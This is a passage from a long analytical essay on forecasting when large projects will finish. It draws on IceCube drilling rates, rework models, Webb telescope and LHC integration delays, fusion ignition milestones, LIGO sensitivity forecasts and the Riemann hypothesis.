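| 2009–10 | 20 | 79 | 2010–11 |
| 2010–11 | 7 | 86 | Finished 18 December 2010 |

The first season's count is almost useless as a measure of drilling speed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which led construction, the crew spent most of that season setting up and testing equipment and had only two weeks to drill and install a string. In the second season the project aimed to install at least ten strings and installed eight. The university reported in *Polar neutrino observatory takes a big step forward* that the crew had to fix problems with the drill early that season. The crew also gained a second drilling tower, so one team could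 lower a string while another prepared the next hole.

By February 2008 the constant-rate forecast had become accurate. CERN Courier's *Construction of IceCube project at the South Pole reaches the halfway point* (2008) reported 18 new strings, four more than planned, and forecast that construction would take three more seasons, which it did. The forecast remained correct even though the plan grew by six strings, because the crew could fit them into the last season.

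Physical limits kept the rate from rising much further. The crew could start a new hole about every 48 hours, so 20 holes required 40 days of continuous work. The summer lasted about three months, and setting up and packing away took part of it. Yeck described 20 strings a season as the best "stretch goal". Fuel was also limited, because aircraft had to bring it to the Pole. The 2008–09 budget allowed 114,000 gallons for 16 holes, but the crew drilled 19 with slightly less fuel.

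The project also spent money to stay on schedule. By May 2009 it had used $36.8 million of its $43.8 million contingency, according to Yeck's accounts. About $16 million of this went to a category that included drill improvements and a larger crew, which grew from 22 people on two shifts to 30 on three. Another $5.9 million paid for an additional season. Benson and colleagues, writing after construction, list seven seasons as a design requirement, so that number may already include the extra one. The project therefore finished in 2010 partly because managers responded to slow early progress. An outsider who forecast a later date from the first two seasons would not have known how much money and labor managers would add.

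### When each forecast worked

A constant-rate forecast worked once crews had all the equipment and people they would get and the recent rate was close to a limit someone could explain. IceCube reached this point after four seasons, with half its originally planned strings installed. CERN's suppliers reached it in mid-2004, well before the halfway mark. The genome centres never reached it, because they were still adding capacity when they ran out of DNA they could finish.

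During a ramp-up, a planned rate can be better than either formula if the workers have already demonstrated it somewhere. The suppliers' performance at separate stages in 2003 was evidence of this kind. Without such evidence, a planned rate is only a target, like the genome project's 500 million bases a year, which was too low.

Growth forecasts should also be checked against the production rate they imply at the finish. Yearly doubling implied about 2 billion bases a year for the genome in April 2003. That was higher than the 1.4 billion the centres reported five months earlier, but not implausibly so, and money was available for more machines. The growth forecast for the dipoles implied almost 160 a month by March 2005. Fessia and colleagues studied the factories and estimated that the main tools could support five or six magnets a week at each supplier, or at most about 80 a month in total.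 For IceCube, repeating the third season's growth of about 60% would have meant drilling 34 holes in the fifth season, which would have taken 68 days of continuous drilling.

These are only three tests, and favourable ones, because all three projects finished and had managers who could buy more capacity when early output was low. A project with the same early curve but a fixed budget, or a single factory that couldn't expand, might have stayed much closer to its first constant-rate forecast.

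## Assembly, testing and hidden rework: when finished parts misled

The Large Hadron Collider's last dipole magnet arrived in November 2006, but CERN didn't record collisions until November 2009. NASA had polished all 18 segments of the James Webb Space Telescope's main mirror by July 2011, but the telescope didn't launch until December 2021. Both counts of parts were accurate, but a part counts as finished once it passes its own tests, and some faults appear only when engineers connect it to other parts. A count of finished parts leaves out the work of taking things apart, repairing them and testing again.

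### The rework cycle

Rework is work that staff must redo because someone finds a fault after managers have counted it as done. In *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper (1993) divides completed work into a fraction q that is sound and a remainder with unnoticed faults, which he calls "undiscovered rework". Progress reports count both as complete. Months or years later, a test or a later task exposes the faults, and staff have to redo the work as well as finish the original tasks. Some of the repairs are faulty too, so staff can end up redoing a task more than once.

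If q stays the same for original work and repairs, the total effort for W tasks is

W · (1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = W / q

Suppose a crew has 100 tasks and completes 5 a month, and 30% of everything it does is faulty. Counting rework, the crew must do 100/0.7, or about 143 tasks, which takes nearly 29 months. The table compares two ways of testing. In both, the tests take no time and the crew redoes faulty tasks at its usual pace.

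| Month | Reported complete, testing only at the end | Reported complete, testing each task after a month | Actually sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 36.5 | 35 |
| 20, before the end-of-project test | 100 | 71.5 | 70 |
| 20, after it | 70 | 71.5 | 70 |
| 26 | 100, then 91 after a retest | 92.5 | 91 |
| 29 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At month 10, a constant-rate forecast from the late-testing reports puts the finish at month 20. The same forecast from the early-testing reports puts it at month 28, because the reported rate is 3.5 tasks a month instead of 5. The early-testing project looks slower for a year and a half, although the two crews are doing equally well.

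If each round of testing lasts two months and the crew waits for the results, the late-testing project needs about five rounds to clear its faults and finishes around month 38. That is almost twice the reported duration, with only 30% of the work faulty.

In this example, early testing makes the reports more accurate but saves no effort. On real projects it usually saves effort too, because it finds faults before people build later tasks on them and have to redo those tasks as well. One of Cooper's clients used to wait until most of the work was complete before testing an integrated prototype, then switched to testing much more and earlier. The managers found the early fault reports "a bit 'scary'", but although testing cost more, the change significantly reduced total time and cost.

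Cooper estimated how much rework real development projects needed. The last column below converts the extra rounds into q.

| Type of development | Extra rounds of work | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Few to 1.5 | 0.40 or more |
| Design of large construction projects | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.29–0.67 |
| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Military aerospace | 4 or more | 0.20 or less |

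These figures are probably too pessimistic for an average project. Cooper was a consultant, and he acknowledges that managers rarely call in consultants when a project is running smoothly. He also left out the building of units to a stable design. CERN's dipoles were built this way and very few had to go back to the factories, which helps explain why the dipole count worked so well.

### The 90% syndrome

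Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, study projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and take about twice as long as planned. A manager at one company told them that its products took, on average, 2.25 times as long as projected. The standard deviation was 85% of the projected time, so the company could predict a finish only to within "plus or minus a project".

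Ford and Sterman followed two chip-design projects, which they call Rattlesnake and Python. The plans assumed that work would pass through design, layout, prototype and testing only once. The constant-rate forecasts in the table are calculated from their figures, using Rattlesnake's average rate up to the deadline and the 1.8% a week they give for Python.

| | Rattlesnake | Python |
|---|---|---|
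| Planned duration | 34 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Reported complete at the deadline | 79% | 73% |
| Constant-rate forecast at the deadline | Week 43 | Week 54 |
| Actual finish | Week 81 | Week 69 |
| Actual ÷ predicted time left | 5.2 | 2.0 |

Rattlesnake's first two prototypes each revealed major problems, so the designers revised the chip twice. After the deadline, Python's weekly progress halved to 0.9%.

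Managers at both firms had overlapped the phases to save time, with designers starting before the specifications were complete. Ford and Sterman simulated Python with different amounts of overlap. In the base case, the team did 55% more work than the project's scope, which implies a q of about 0.65. Increasing the overlap by half shortened the project by 22% but raised the share of the scope that reached the customer with errors from 5% to 6.7%. With more overlap, teams do much of the work in each phase before anyone has checked the earlier work it depends on.

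People also have reasons to hide faults. Ford and Sterman's companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), models teams that conceal known rework from managers and colleagues, and finds that concealment can make the syndrome worse. But reports can overstate progress even when nobody is dishonest. Cooper describes a 1,000-person project that seemed between two-thirds and three-quarters complete, and seemed no further along a year later. By his analysis, it had gone from about 30% to about 60% complete, but staff had found enough old faults during the year to cancel out that progress in the reports.

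### The Webb telescope's parts

Webb is an infrared observatory with a 6.5-metre mirror and a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court. Both had to fold to fit inside a rocket and open in space. In 2001, a committee of American astronomers ranked it their highest priority among large space missions. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Next Great Observatory* (2011), the committee expected it to cost $1 billion and launch in 2007. NASA's 2009 baseline set the launch for June 2014, and its 2011 replan moved it to October 2018. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) put the estimated cost after the replan at almost nine times the 1999 projection.

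NASA presented the 2011 plan alongside encouraging figures for hardware progress. In July, *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Program Status and Replan* (Howard, 2011) reported to an advisory committee that 75% of the flight hardware, by mass, was ready to be fabricated, in fabrication, in test or delivered. That figure included parts that nobody had started to make. In October, *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Program Status* (Howard, 2011) responded to a question about the share by cost with a breakdown of the $3.5 billion spent so far, which doesn't show how much of the telescope had been built.

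The mirror count was more reliable, but it had little to do with the launch date. The July schedule left 43 months between finishing the segments and mounting them on the telescope, so finishing them sooner would only have lengthened the wait.

The next table lists NASA's launch dates and scores them by remaining time. The dates and hardware status come from NASA and GAO, and the last three columns are calculated.

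| Forecast made | Promised launch | State of the hardware | Months predicted | Months taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2011 | Oct 2018 | All mirror segments assembled | 85 | 123 | 1.4 |
| Dec 2016 (date unchanged) | Oct 2018 | Most hardware delivered, two of five integration efforts complete | 22 | 60 | 2.7 |
| Sep 2017 | Mar–Jun 2019 | Spacecraft integration slower than planned | 18–21 | 51 | 2.4–2.8 |
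| Mar 2018 | About May 2020 | All flight hardware complete | 26 | 45 | 1.7 |
| Jun 2018 | Mar 2021 | Still two of five integration efforts complete | 33 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Jul 2020 | Oct 2021 | Observatory in one piece, final tests ahead | 15 | 17 | 1.1 |

The forecasts were worst in 2016 and 2017, when the project had nearly all its parts. In December 2016, GAO reported that Webb was still within its committed schedule but warned that it was in its riskiest phase. By early 2018, according to GAO, the project had used up all its schedule reserve, the time set aside for problems. A month later, NASA announced that all the flight hardware was complete and, in the same release, postponed the launch by about a year.

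A count of finished integration efforts would have been more useful than the hardware count. NASA and Northrop Grumman, its main contractor, completed two of the five efforts in March 2016. Three years later, GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) still listed the other three as unfinished, although the hardware count had risen to 100% in that time.

### Webb's faults

Most of the faults that delayed Webb in these years were small mistakes in handling or assembling finished parts. The table is based on GAO's list.

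| When | What went wrong | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | Part of a sunshield boom suffered irreparable damage during vacuum-sealing for shipment | 3 weeks |
| Apr 2017 | A technician applied too much voltage to pressure sensors in the propulsion system | 1.25 months, including sunshield problems |
| May 2017 | Thruster valves leaked, probably because workers had cleaned them with the wrong solvent | 2 months |
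| Autumn 2017 | The first practice unfolding of the sunshield took 30 days longer than planned | Up to 3 months |
| Oct 2017 | Engineers found tears in the sunshield | 2 months |
| Apr 2018 | Fasteners on the sunshield's cover came loose in an acoustic test | 5.5 months |

Two of these faults arose from earlier fixes and required more rework. While reinstalling the repaired thrusters, a technician damaged one by applying too much voltage, which delayed the work by another month. The fasteners came loose because engineers had worried that bolts might snag the sunshield, so workers tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts, where the nuts didn't lock. Engineers couldn't test the cover realistically on its own, so they discovered the problem only after installing the cover on the spacecraft.

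The losses in the table add up to about 14 months, roughly half of the 29-month delay that NASA announced in June 2018. The new schedule also added 9.6 months of reserve. Ordinary work was also going slowly. An independent review board found that the project completed only about 50% of its scheduled tasks between July 2017 and March 2018 (NASA, 2018). The project had performed well against its schedule until integration and testing of the spacecraft and sunshield began. In Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021*, the board's chairman, Tom Young, blamed human errors, undetected problems built into the hardware, inexperience with things like the sunshield, excessive optimism and the system's complexity.

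The board also forecast too early a date. It calculated an 80% chance that Webb would be ready by 23 March 2021, but said it had left out risks it could not model. Those risks included further mistakes of the kind that had just delayed the project by months. In October 2019, NASA ran a new analysis and put the chance of a March 2021 launch at 12%. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) reported that the project had by then used about 76% of its reserve, though it was less than halfway from the replan to the promised launch.

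NASA moved the launch date to October 2021, citing technical problems and the pandemic. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) found that NASA had already begun to use reserves meant for later work, partly to repair new tears in the sunshield, and that problems with the European rocket would probably delay the launch further. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, and the sunshield and mirror opened as planned. The tests had delayed the telescope by years, but they exposed faults that nobody could have repaired in orbit.

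### The collider after its magnets

When the last dipole arrived in November 2006, CERN planned to produce the first collisions, at low energy, a year later. In March 2007, the supports inside a set of focusing magnets beside one of the detectors broke during a pressure test. CERN cancelled the low-energy run and moved the start to May 2008. The first beam went round the ring on 10 September 2008.

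Nine days later, engineers were raising the current in one of the collider's eight sectors when a connection between two magnets failed. The magnets carry current without resistance, but the soldered joint between their cables had some resistance and heated up. An electrical arc punctured the vessel that held the liquid helium coolant, and the escaping helium pushed magnets weighing many tonnes off their supports. CERN had to bring 53 magnets to the surface, replacing 37 with spares and repairing the other 16.

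CERN had tested every dipole at operating temperature, as the production count required. But crews joined the magnets in the tunnel, and only powering a whole sector could test the roughly 10,000 joints between them. Before the first beam, CERN had powered seven sectors to 9,300 amperes but the eighth only to 7,000. The joint failed in the eighth sector, at 8,700 amperes.

The repairs also took longer than forecast. CERN first expected at least two months of downtime, then a restart in spring 2009, then in late September. Beam returned on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the fault, and the first collisions followed three days later. CERN had forecast a 12-month wait when the last dipole arrived, but it took 36 months. Even then, CERN ran the machine at about half its design energy because other joints might also be weak. It reinforced them during a long shutdown in 2013 and 2014, and the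 machine reached 93% of its design energy in 2015.

### How much of the delay comes from integration

In its 2019 report, GAO described integration and testing as the stage where projects most often uncover problems and fall behind schedule, citing its earlier audits of the Space Launch System and Webb. Those audits are good evidence about two troubled projects, but they don't show how much of the delay across NASA's missions occurs in each phase.

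Webb's record is more mixed than the remark suggests, because less than half of its delay arose during integration and testing. The telescope launched 90 months after its 2009 baseline date. NASA added 52 of those months in the 2011 replan, before most of the integration had begun. GAO blamed technical and management problems, the contractor's performance, thin cost reserves and badly timed funding. The other 38 months came during integration and testing, some of them because of the pandemic and the rocket. Those 38 months account for nearly all of the unexpected delay after the parts were ready.

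Problems at this stage are also harder to work around. Once the parts are in one machine, most of the remaining tasks have to happen in sequence, as at ITER, so a month's delay on a valve can delay the launch by a month. Staff costs also continue during a delay. The review board estimated that Webb was spending $34.7 million a month, and that the 29-month delay would cost about $1 billion.

### A telescope that kept its dates

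NASA's next large observatory, the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, completed integration without delaying its launch. It lifted off on a Falcon Heavy rocket on 30 August (NASA, 2026). ABC7 New York's *NASA launches Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope from Florida* (2026) reported that the launch was nine months ahead of schedule.

In 2020, NASA committed to launching Roman by October 2026, and in 2021 it moved the date to May 2027, mainly because of the pandemic. Roman was one or two months ahead of the original date, which is still a strong result because the project recovered all the time the revision had added.

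NASA joined Roman's two main sections in November 2025 and hoped to launch as early as autumn 2026. Roman took nine months from that point, while Webb launched 28 months after its two halves were joined in August 2019. Design partly explains the difference. Roman's main mirror, which NASA inherited from an American spy-satellite agency, is a single piece 2.4 metres across, the same size as Hubble's. Unlike Webb, Roman has no folding mirror and no five-layer sunshield to stow, tear and repair. Finished parts are a better sign that a system is nearly finished when engineers have built something similar before.

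One stage of testing also remains after a successful launch. collectSPACE's *NASA launches Roman Space Telescope to provide wide view of cosmos* (2026) reported that Roman would take three months to reach its observing position, so its early launch is evidence about integration on the ground but not yet about performance in space.

### Signs of hidden rework

A forecaster can look for several warning signs before the official date moves:

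- Repeated tests keep finding faults. Cooper suggests dividing the number of revisions in one round by the number of items released in the round before, and subtracting the result from 1 to estimate q. If 500 drawings led to 350 revised ones, q is about 0.3. If q doesn't rise from round to round, the end is a long way off.
- Managers postpone tests or make them less thorough. Engineers at one manufacturer told Ford and Sterman that they would probably skip a formal analysis of possible failures for the first prototype and do it for the second. At CERN, the one sector that had not reached full test current before the first beam was the one that failed.
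- Reserve runs out faster than time. Goddard, the NASA centre that managed Webb, requires at least two months of reserve for each year between the start of integration and shipment. A project that uses more than this has little protection against the next fault.
- Staff are already working at full stretch. In 2018, 70% of Webb's scheduled work assumed six- or seven-day weeks, so the team had few spare days in which to catch up. Tired people also make more mistakes.
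- Problems look milder in reports to senior officials. Webb's monthly reports were consistent about its risks, but the review board found that quarterly summaries could be read as playing them down.

A forecaster could have used some of these signs to estimate roughly when Webb would launch. The review board finished its report at the end of May 2018, when NASA's target was still May 2020, 24 months away. If the project kept completing half of what it scheduled, those 24 months of work would take 48, and Webb would launch in May 2022. Webb actually launched in December 2021, so that forecast would have been five months too late, while NASA's was 19 months too early and the board's was nine months too early. But the estimate depends on the period used. In March 2018, the project completed 90% of its scheduled tasks, and a forecast based on that month alone would have put the launch in the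 summer of 2020.

These signs come mostly from projects that ran late. Some projects that finished on time may also have worked weekends and drawn on their reserves early, but nobody commissions independent reviews to explain on-time telescope launches.

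## When the remaining step is an unsolved problem

In 2018, Webb's engineers had years of repairs and tests ahead of them, but they knew how to do each job. Completion is harder to forecast when nobody yet knows how to reach the goal. A forecaster can still extrapolate a performance measure toward such a goal, but only by assuming that whatever has raised the measure so far will keep raising it. In laser fusion, computer models failed to capture effects that held the experiments back. Magnetic fusion reached the limits of its existing machines, and a famous problem in mathematics needed a different method.

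### Laser fusion and the 2012 deadline

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder that holds a capsule of deuterium and tritium. X-rays from the cylinder blast away the outside of the capsule, which crushes the fuel inside. Helium nuclei from the first fusion reactions can then heat the remaining fuel and set off more reactions. NIF's goal was ignition, which the US National Academies had defined as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivers.

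The $3.5 billion facility opened in 2009, seven years late. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reports that its National Ignition Campaign formally began in October 2010 and had until 30 September 2012 to succeed. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* attributes the confidence behind the plan to models developed over years of lower-energy experiments, which had predicted that 1.8 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy would be enough.

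The campaign tracked its progress with the experimental ignition threshold factor, or ITFX, which combines the number of neutrons a shot produces with the areal density of the compressed fuel (its density times its thickness). According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013), the formula came from a fit to hundreds of simulations, and a score of 1 meant a 50% chance of ignition.

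In November 2011, Steve Koonin, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, reported that ITFX had risen fivefold since June, to 0.1. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011) quotes him as calling this "roughly in accord with the campaign plan". At that pace, the tenfold increase still needed for ignition would have taken another six or seven months, until about May 2012, well before the deadline.

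When outside experts reviewed the campaign on 31 May 2012, ITFX was still 0.1. In *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, Crandall (2012) summarised their view that ignition by the end of the year was "highly unlikely". The campaign ended that September without achieving ignition.

How far NIF was from the goal depended heavily on the measure. Most of the figures below come from the National Research Council, and the last column is mostly calculated from them.

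| Measure | Best result by late 2012 | Needed | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser energy | Over 1.8 MJ | 1.8 MJ, according to the models | 100% |
| Areal density of the fuel | 1.25 g/cm² | 1.5 g/cm² (design value) | 83% |
| Temperature | About 4 keV | About 5 keV | 80% |
| Pressure × confinement time | About 18 gigabar-nanoseconds | Over 30 | About half |
| Pressure | 100–130 gigabars | Over 300 | Up to 43% |
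| ITFX | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

(A keV is a unit that physicists use for temperature, equal to about 11.6 million degrees. A gigabar is roughly a billion times atmospheric pressure.)

The last figure looks much worse partly because ITFX is the cube of the ratio of achieved to required pressure × confinement time. The cube root of 0.1 is 0.46, so "10% of the way" and "almost halfway" described the same experiments. The highest temperature and the highest areal density also came from different shots, so no single experiment was as close as the top rows suggest.

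### What the models left out

The simulations had predicted that capsules like NIF's would ignite, or at least show substantial self-heating. By November 2011 the physicists had adjusted the simulations by hand to correct for known errors, but the best shots still produced only 20% of the predicted yield.

Driving the capsule inward faster should make the fuel hotter, and the design called for 370 kilometres per second. But above about 300, instabilities on the capsule's outer surface apparently carried shell material into the fuel, and the neutron yield fell sharply. Reviewers called this a "mix cliff". The campaign could not keep improving its results by increasing the speed, and a trend fitted to slower implosions would not have predicted the drop. The X-rays also drove the capsule less efficiently than expected, and the compressed fuel was lopsided.

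Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) quotes Christopher Deeney, an official at the agency that funded the work, as saying the schedule was "predicated on the ICF [inertial confinement fusion] codes being a good guide." Deeney and a colleague declined to give a new date.

They were right to decline. A fivefold error in predicted yield was a serious early warning about the deadline, even while ITFX was on plan, and by July 2012 the reviewers could confidently rule the deadline out. But the data weren't enough to tell whether NIF would ever ignite. Some reviewers thought the mixing made it doubtful that the laser had enough energy, while several were optimistic about ignition "within a few years", though it ended up taking ten.

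### Ignition in 2022

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the yields of NIF's best-known shots. The growth forecasts in the table are based on these yields, starting from 17 kilojoules (kJ) in November 2013. The threshold is 1.9 megajoules (MJ), about the laser energy of most of these shots.

| Forecast made | Best yield so far | Doubling time since 2013 | Forecast ignition |
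|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 53 kJ | 2.3 years | Mid-2029 |
| November 2019 | 56 kJ | 3.5 years | Mid-2037 |
| February 2021 | 170 kJ | 2.2 years | Autumn 2028 |
| August 2021 | 1,300 kJ | 1.2 years | April 2022 |
| Actual | | | December 2022 |

The 2011 forecast was more than ten years too early, and the 2019 forecast was more than 14 years too late. Only the forecast from August 2021 came close, and by then NIF had produced about two-thirds of the energy it needed.

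The yield jumped in 2021 because of self-heating. In the August shot, the helium nuclei heated the fuel enough for the reaction to spread. The temperature reached 10.9 keV, compared with 4.5 keV in the best shot of 2017, and the yield was about 25 times as high. But the product of density, temperature and confinement time was no higher than in 2017, because fuel that ignites also flies apart sooner. Near a threshold like this, modest improvements in compression can greatly increase output, so the yield stays low for years and then rises sharply.

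Physicists knew about self-heating and expected a jump, but they couldn't say exactly where it would occur. In slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a designer plotted NIF's experiments against the conditions for a spreading burn and noted that the boundary "is uncertain".

The August 2021 shot met one physical definition of ignition but not the National Academies' definition, because the laser had delivered more energy than the fuel released. A shot in September 2022 used slightly more laser energy and yielded slightly less fusion energy, 1.2 MJ. On 5 December 2022, NIF produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from about 2.05 MJ of laser light.

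The ten years of work depended on several advances rather than a single breakthrough. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), a summary of a review by NIF's scientists, credits better models, detailed three-dimensional simulations, new instruments, smoother progress in capsule quality and a more energetic laser. In 2012 nobody could have scheduled most of these advances, because the team still had to find out which faults mattered.

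Yields have kept rising since, though unevenly. NIF reached 5.2 MJ in February 2024, only 4.1 MJ in its best-known shot that November, and 8.6 MJ in April 2025, more than four times the laser energy. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) attributes the record to a new way of adding other elements to the capsule wall, which seems to make the implosion more tolerant of mixing. Debris had damaged the laser's optics, so in early 2026 NIF was temporarily limiting the laser energy to 1.9 MJ. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ of laser energy should produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy. NIF plans to start using it in 2032 if funding arrives, but that date again depends on how capsules behave in conditions nobody has tested.

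Ignition is also far short of what a power station needs. The comparison counts only the laser light that reaches the target, not the electricity that runs the laser. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) estimated that practical laser fusion would probably need at least 100 times as much energy out as in.

### The triple product and its plateau

Tokamaks such as ITER confine a much thinner plasma with magnets, for seconds instead of billionths of a second. Researchers often judge them by the triple product, n · T · τ, which gives a single number they can compare across machines. Here n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, which measures how slowly the plasma loses heat.

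In Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, the best tokamak result, in keV-seconds per cubic metre, rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969 (the Soviet T-3) to 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ in February 1995 (Princeton's TFTR). That is a 40,000-fold increase in 26 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. No tokamak has beaten the TFTR result since.

ITER's projected triple product is about nine times TFTR's. A forecaster who extended the whole trend in 1995 would have expected someone to reach ITER's level in about 2000. But the rise had already slowed, with a doubling time of about four years since 1984, and a forecast based only on that period would have been about 2008. Wurzel and Hsu now list ITER's result for 2039, when ITER plans to start using deuterium-tritium fuel. Allowing for the slowdown improved the forecast but still left it far too early.

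The table below shows why the next advance needs a new machine. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a compact tokamak with very strong magnets.

| | TFTR | SPARC (projected) | ITER (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1995 | 2027 | 2039 |
| Temperature (keV) | 43 | 20 | 20 |
| Density (10²⁰ per m³) | 0.66 | 4 | 1 |
| Confinement time (seconds) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 3.7 |
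| Triple product (10²⁰ keV s/m³) | 7.9 | 62 | 74 |

TFTR's plasma was already hotter than ITER or SPARC needs. ITER is supposed to hold its heat 13 times as long as TFTR did, mostly because it is much larger, while SPARC relies mainly on plasma six times as dense. Adjusting an old machine would not have produced either change.

Wurzel and Hsu report that people commonly blame the slowdown on cost, which exceeds $25 billion for ITER. A plateau like this mostly reflects how long governments took to agree on, pay for and build the next machine, and gives little evidence about whether the physics works. A forecaster should therefore predict the date of the next point on the curve as they would predict when a construction project will finish. Like ITER's, SPARC's projected date has slipped, moving from 2025 to 2027 between the 2021 and 2025 editions of the compilation.

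The old machines were also used for other purposes. JET, a European tokamak in England, set records for total fusion energy in deuterium-tritium experiments in 2021 and 2023, but its operators were preparing for ITER and weren't trying to raise the triple product.

A higher triple product doesn't always mean more fusion power per unit of heating. Density and confinement time can compensate for each other, but temperature has a useful range of roughly 10 to 30 keV. TFTR's record shot was above that range, and its fusion power was only 16% of the heating power. JET reached 63% in 1997 with a lower triple product.

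Even the existing physics was not fully understood. In 1982, researchers discovered that a plasma can suddenly start holding its heat much better once the heating power is high enough. Designers could use this effect, but Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that nobody could reliably predict the necessary power until a Swiss team published a model this year.

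### Gravitational-wave detectors, where the physics was known

LIGO consists of two American detectors that measure tiny stretches in space caused by distant collisions. Researchers track its progress by range, the average distance at which one detector could pick up two merging neutron stars. The design called for a range of 190 megaparsecs (Mpc). One megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years.

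LIGO's scientists published forecasts so that astronomers could plan their own observations. *Prospects for Observing and Localizing Gravitational-Wave Transients* (Abbott, 2013) is a planning paper that the LIGO collaboration has revised several times with its partners, including the team behind Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The 2018 version compares the first two observing runs with the forecasts and predicts the third.

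| Detector and run | Forecast range (Mpc) | Achieved range (Mpc) |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO, 2015–16 | 40–80 | 60–80 |
| LIGO, 2016–17 | 80–120 | 60–100 |
| Virgo, August 2017 | 20–65 | 25–30 |
| LIGO, 2019–20 | 120–170 | About 110 and 135 at the two sites |
| Virgo, 2019–20 | 65–85 | About 45–50 |

After a good first run, LIGO fell somewhat short of its forecast range in the second and third. The 2018 paper also forecast a range of 190 Mpc by 2020, barring unexpected obstacles, but the range was still roughly 160 Mpc in the fourth run, which ended in 2025. Still, the range rose in every run, and the forecast errors were modest. In the second run, the midpoint of the achieved range was 20% below the midpoint of the forecast.

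The forecasts were this good because the scientists could calculate how much each source of noise limited the range, and could list the changes that would reduce that noise. Between the second and third runs they planned to deliver more laser power, install a source of "squeezed" light that lowers quantum noise, and remove technical faults, and they already knew how each change should help. They couldn't schedule the time they would spend on unexpected problems, and Abbott warned that this made firm predictions impossible.

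In 2017, Virgo's mirrors hung from steel wires instead of glass fibres, and its team knew that this would limit the detector's range to 40–60 Mpc. Virgo reached only half of that. A forecast is easier to correct when engineers can separate a known limit from an unexplained shortfall like this one.

Even small shortfalls in range mattered to the astronomers, because the number of detectable mergers grows with the volume of space a detector covers, and so with the cube of its range. At 80 Mpc instead of 100, LIGO could expect to detect only about half as many neutron-star mergers.

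LIGO's most important result, the first detection of gravitational waves, came in September 2015, during a test period just before its first official run, when its range was less than half the design value. The signal came from two merging black holes, which LIGO could detect much farther away than neutron stars. The discovery date therefore depended on how often black holes merge as well as on the detectors, and a forecast based only on instrument performance would have left out the merger rate.

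The contrast with NIF suggests that a forecaster with no expertise in the field can make a simple check by comparing the latest experimental results with what the models predicted in advance. LIGO's scientists were off by about a fifth in 2017, while NIF's were off by a factor of five in 2011, even after adjusting their simulations. NIF's error was a good reason to distrust any completion date based on the same models, however smoothly ITFX had been rising.

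### The Riemann hypothesis

A method that nobody has found yet can also solve a problem far sooner than the progress curve implies. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, usually called the critical line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers, and its non-trivial zeros are the points where it equals zero, apart from a well-understood set.

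One measure of progress was the share of those zeros that mathematicians could prove were on the line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share was greater than zero. Norman Levinson raised it to a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey to two-fifths in 1989. By 2020, a team of four had raised it to just over five-twelfths, or 41.7%.

At the average rate since 1974, the share would have reached 100% in about 2340. At the slower rate since 1989, it would have taken until after 3100. Even 100% would not have been a proof, because the share is a limit over infinitely many zeros and allows exceptions.

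Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI system, Claude. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running four separate computer checks on the proof, which all finished without errors.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes three steps. The first and hardest puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes and their powers, using tools from other areas of number theory. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with that limit. The third uses the zeta function's symmetry, which pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, to rule out zeros on both sides. None of these steps required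 raising the share from 41.7% to 50% or 60%.

The share had measured how far one family of techniques could go. Its slow rise was evidence that those techniques were unlikely to prove the hypothesis soon, but it had almost no bearing on when a different approach might succeed. In July 2024, Quanta Magazine's *'Sensational' Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* said that mathematicians had "no idea how to prove" the hypothesis. The proof came 28 months later. When experts say that nobody knows how to solve a problem, they are describing current knowledge, and a solution may still come soon.

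Stalled problems may not all end this way. The Riemann hypothesis is a convenient example because somebody has now solved it, after 167 years. In 2024, a forecaster could have learned more from the improving mathematical ability of AI systems than from the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line, but could not have used either to predict the date of this proof.

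## Turning early performance into a date and a range

Most large projects, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, consist mainly of work that somebody knows how to do. Their early records can support a date, provided the forecaster also gives a range that reflects how far similar forecasts have missed. For a project with a plan and regular progress reports, the forecast takes four steps:

1. Compare the project's pace so far with its plan, and extend that pace to the end.
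2. Add time for work that the plan or the reports leave out, such as integration.
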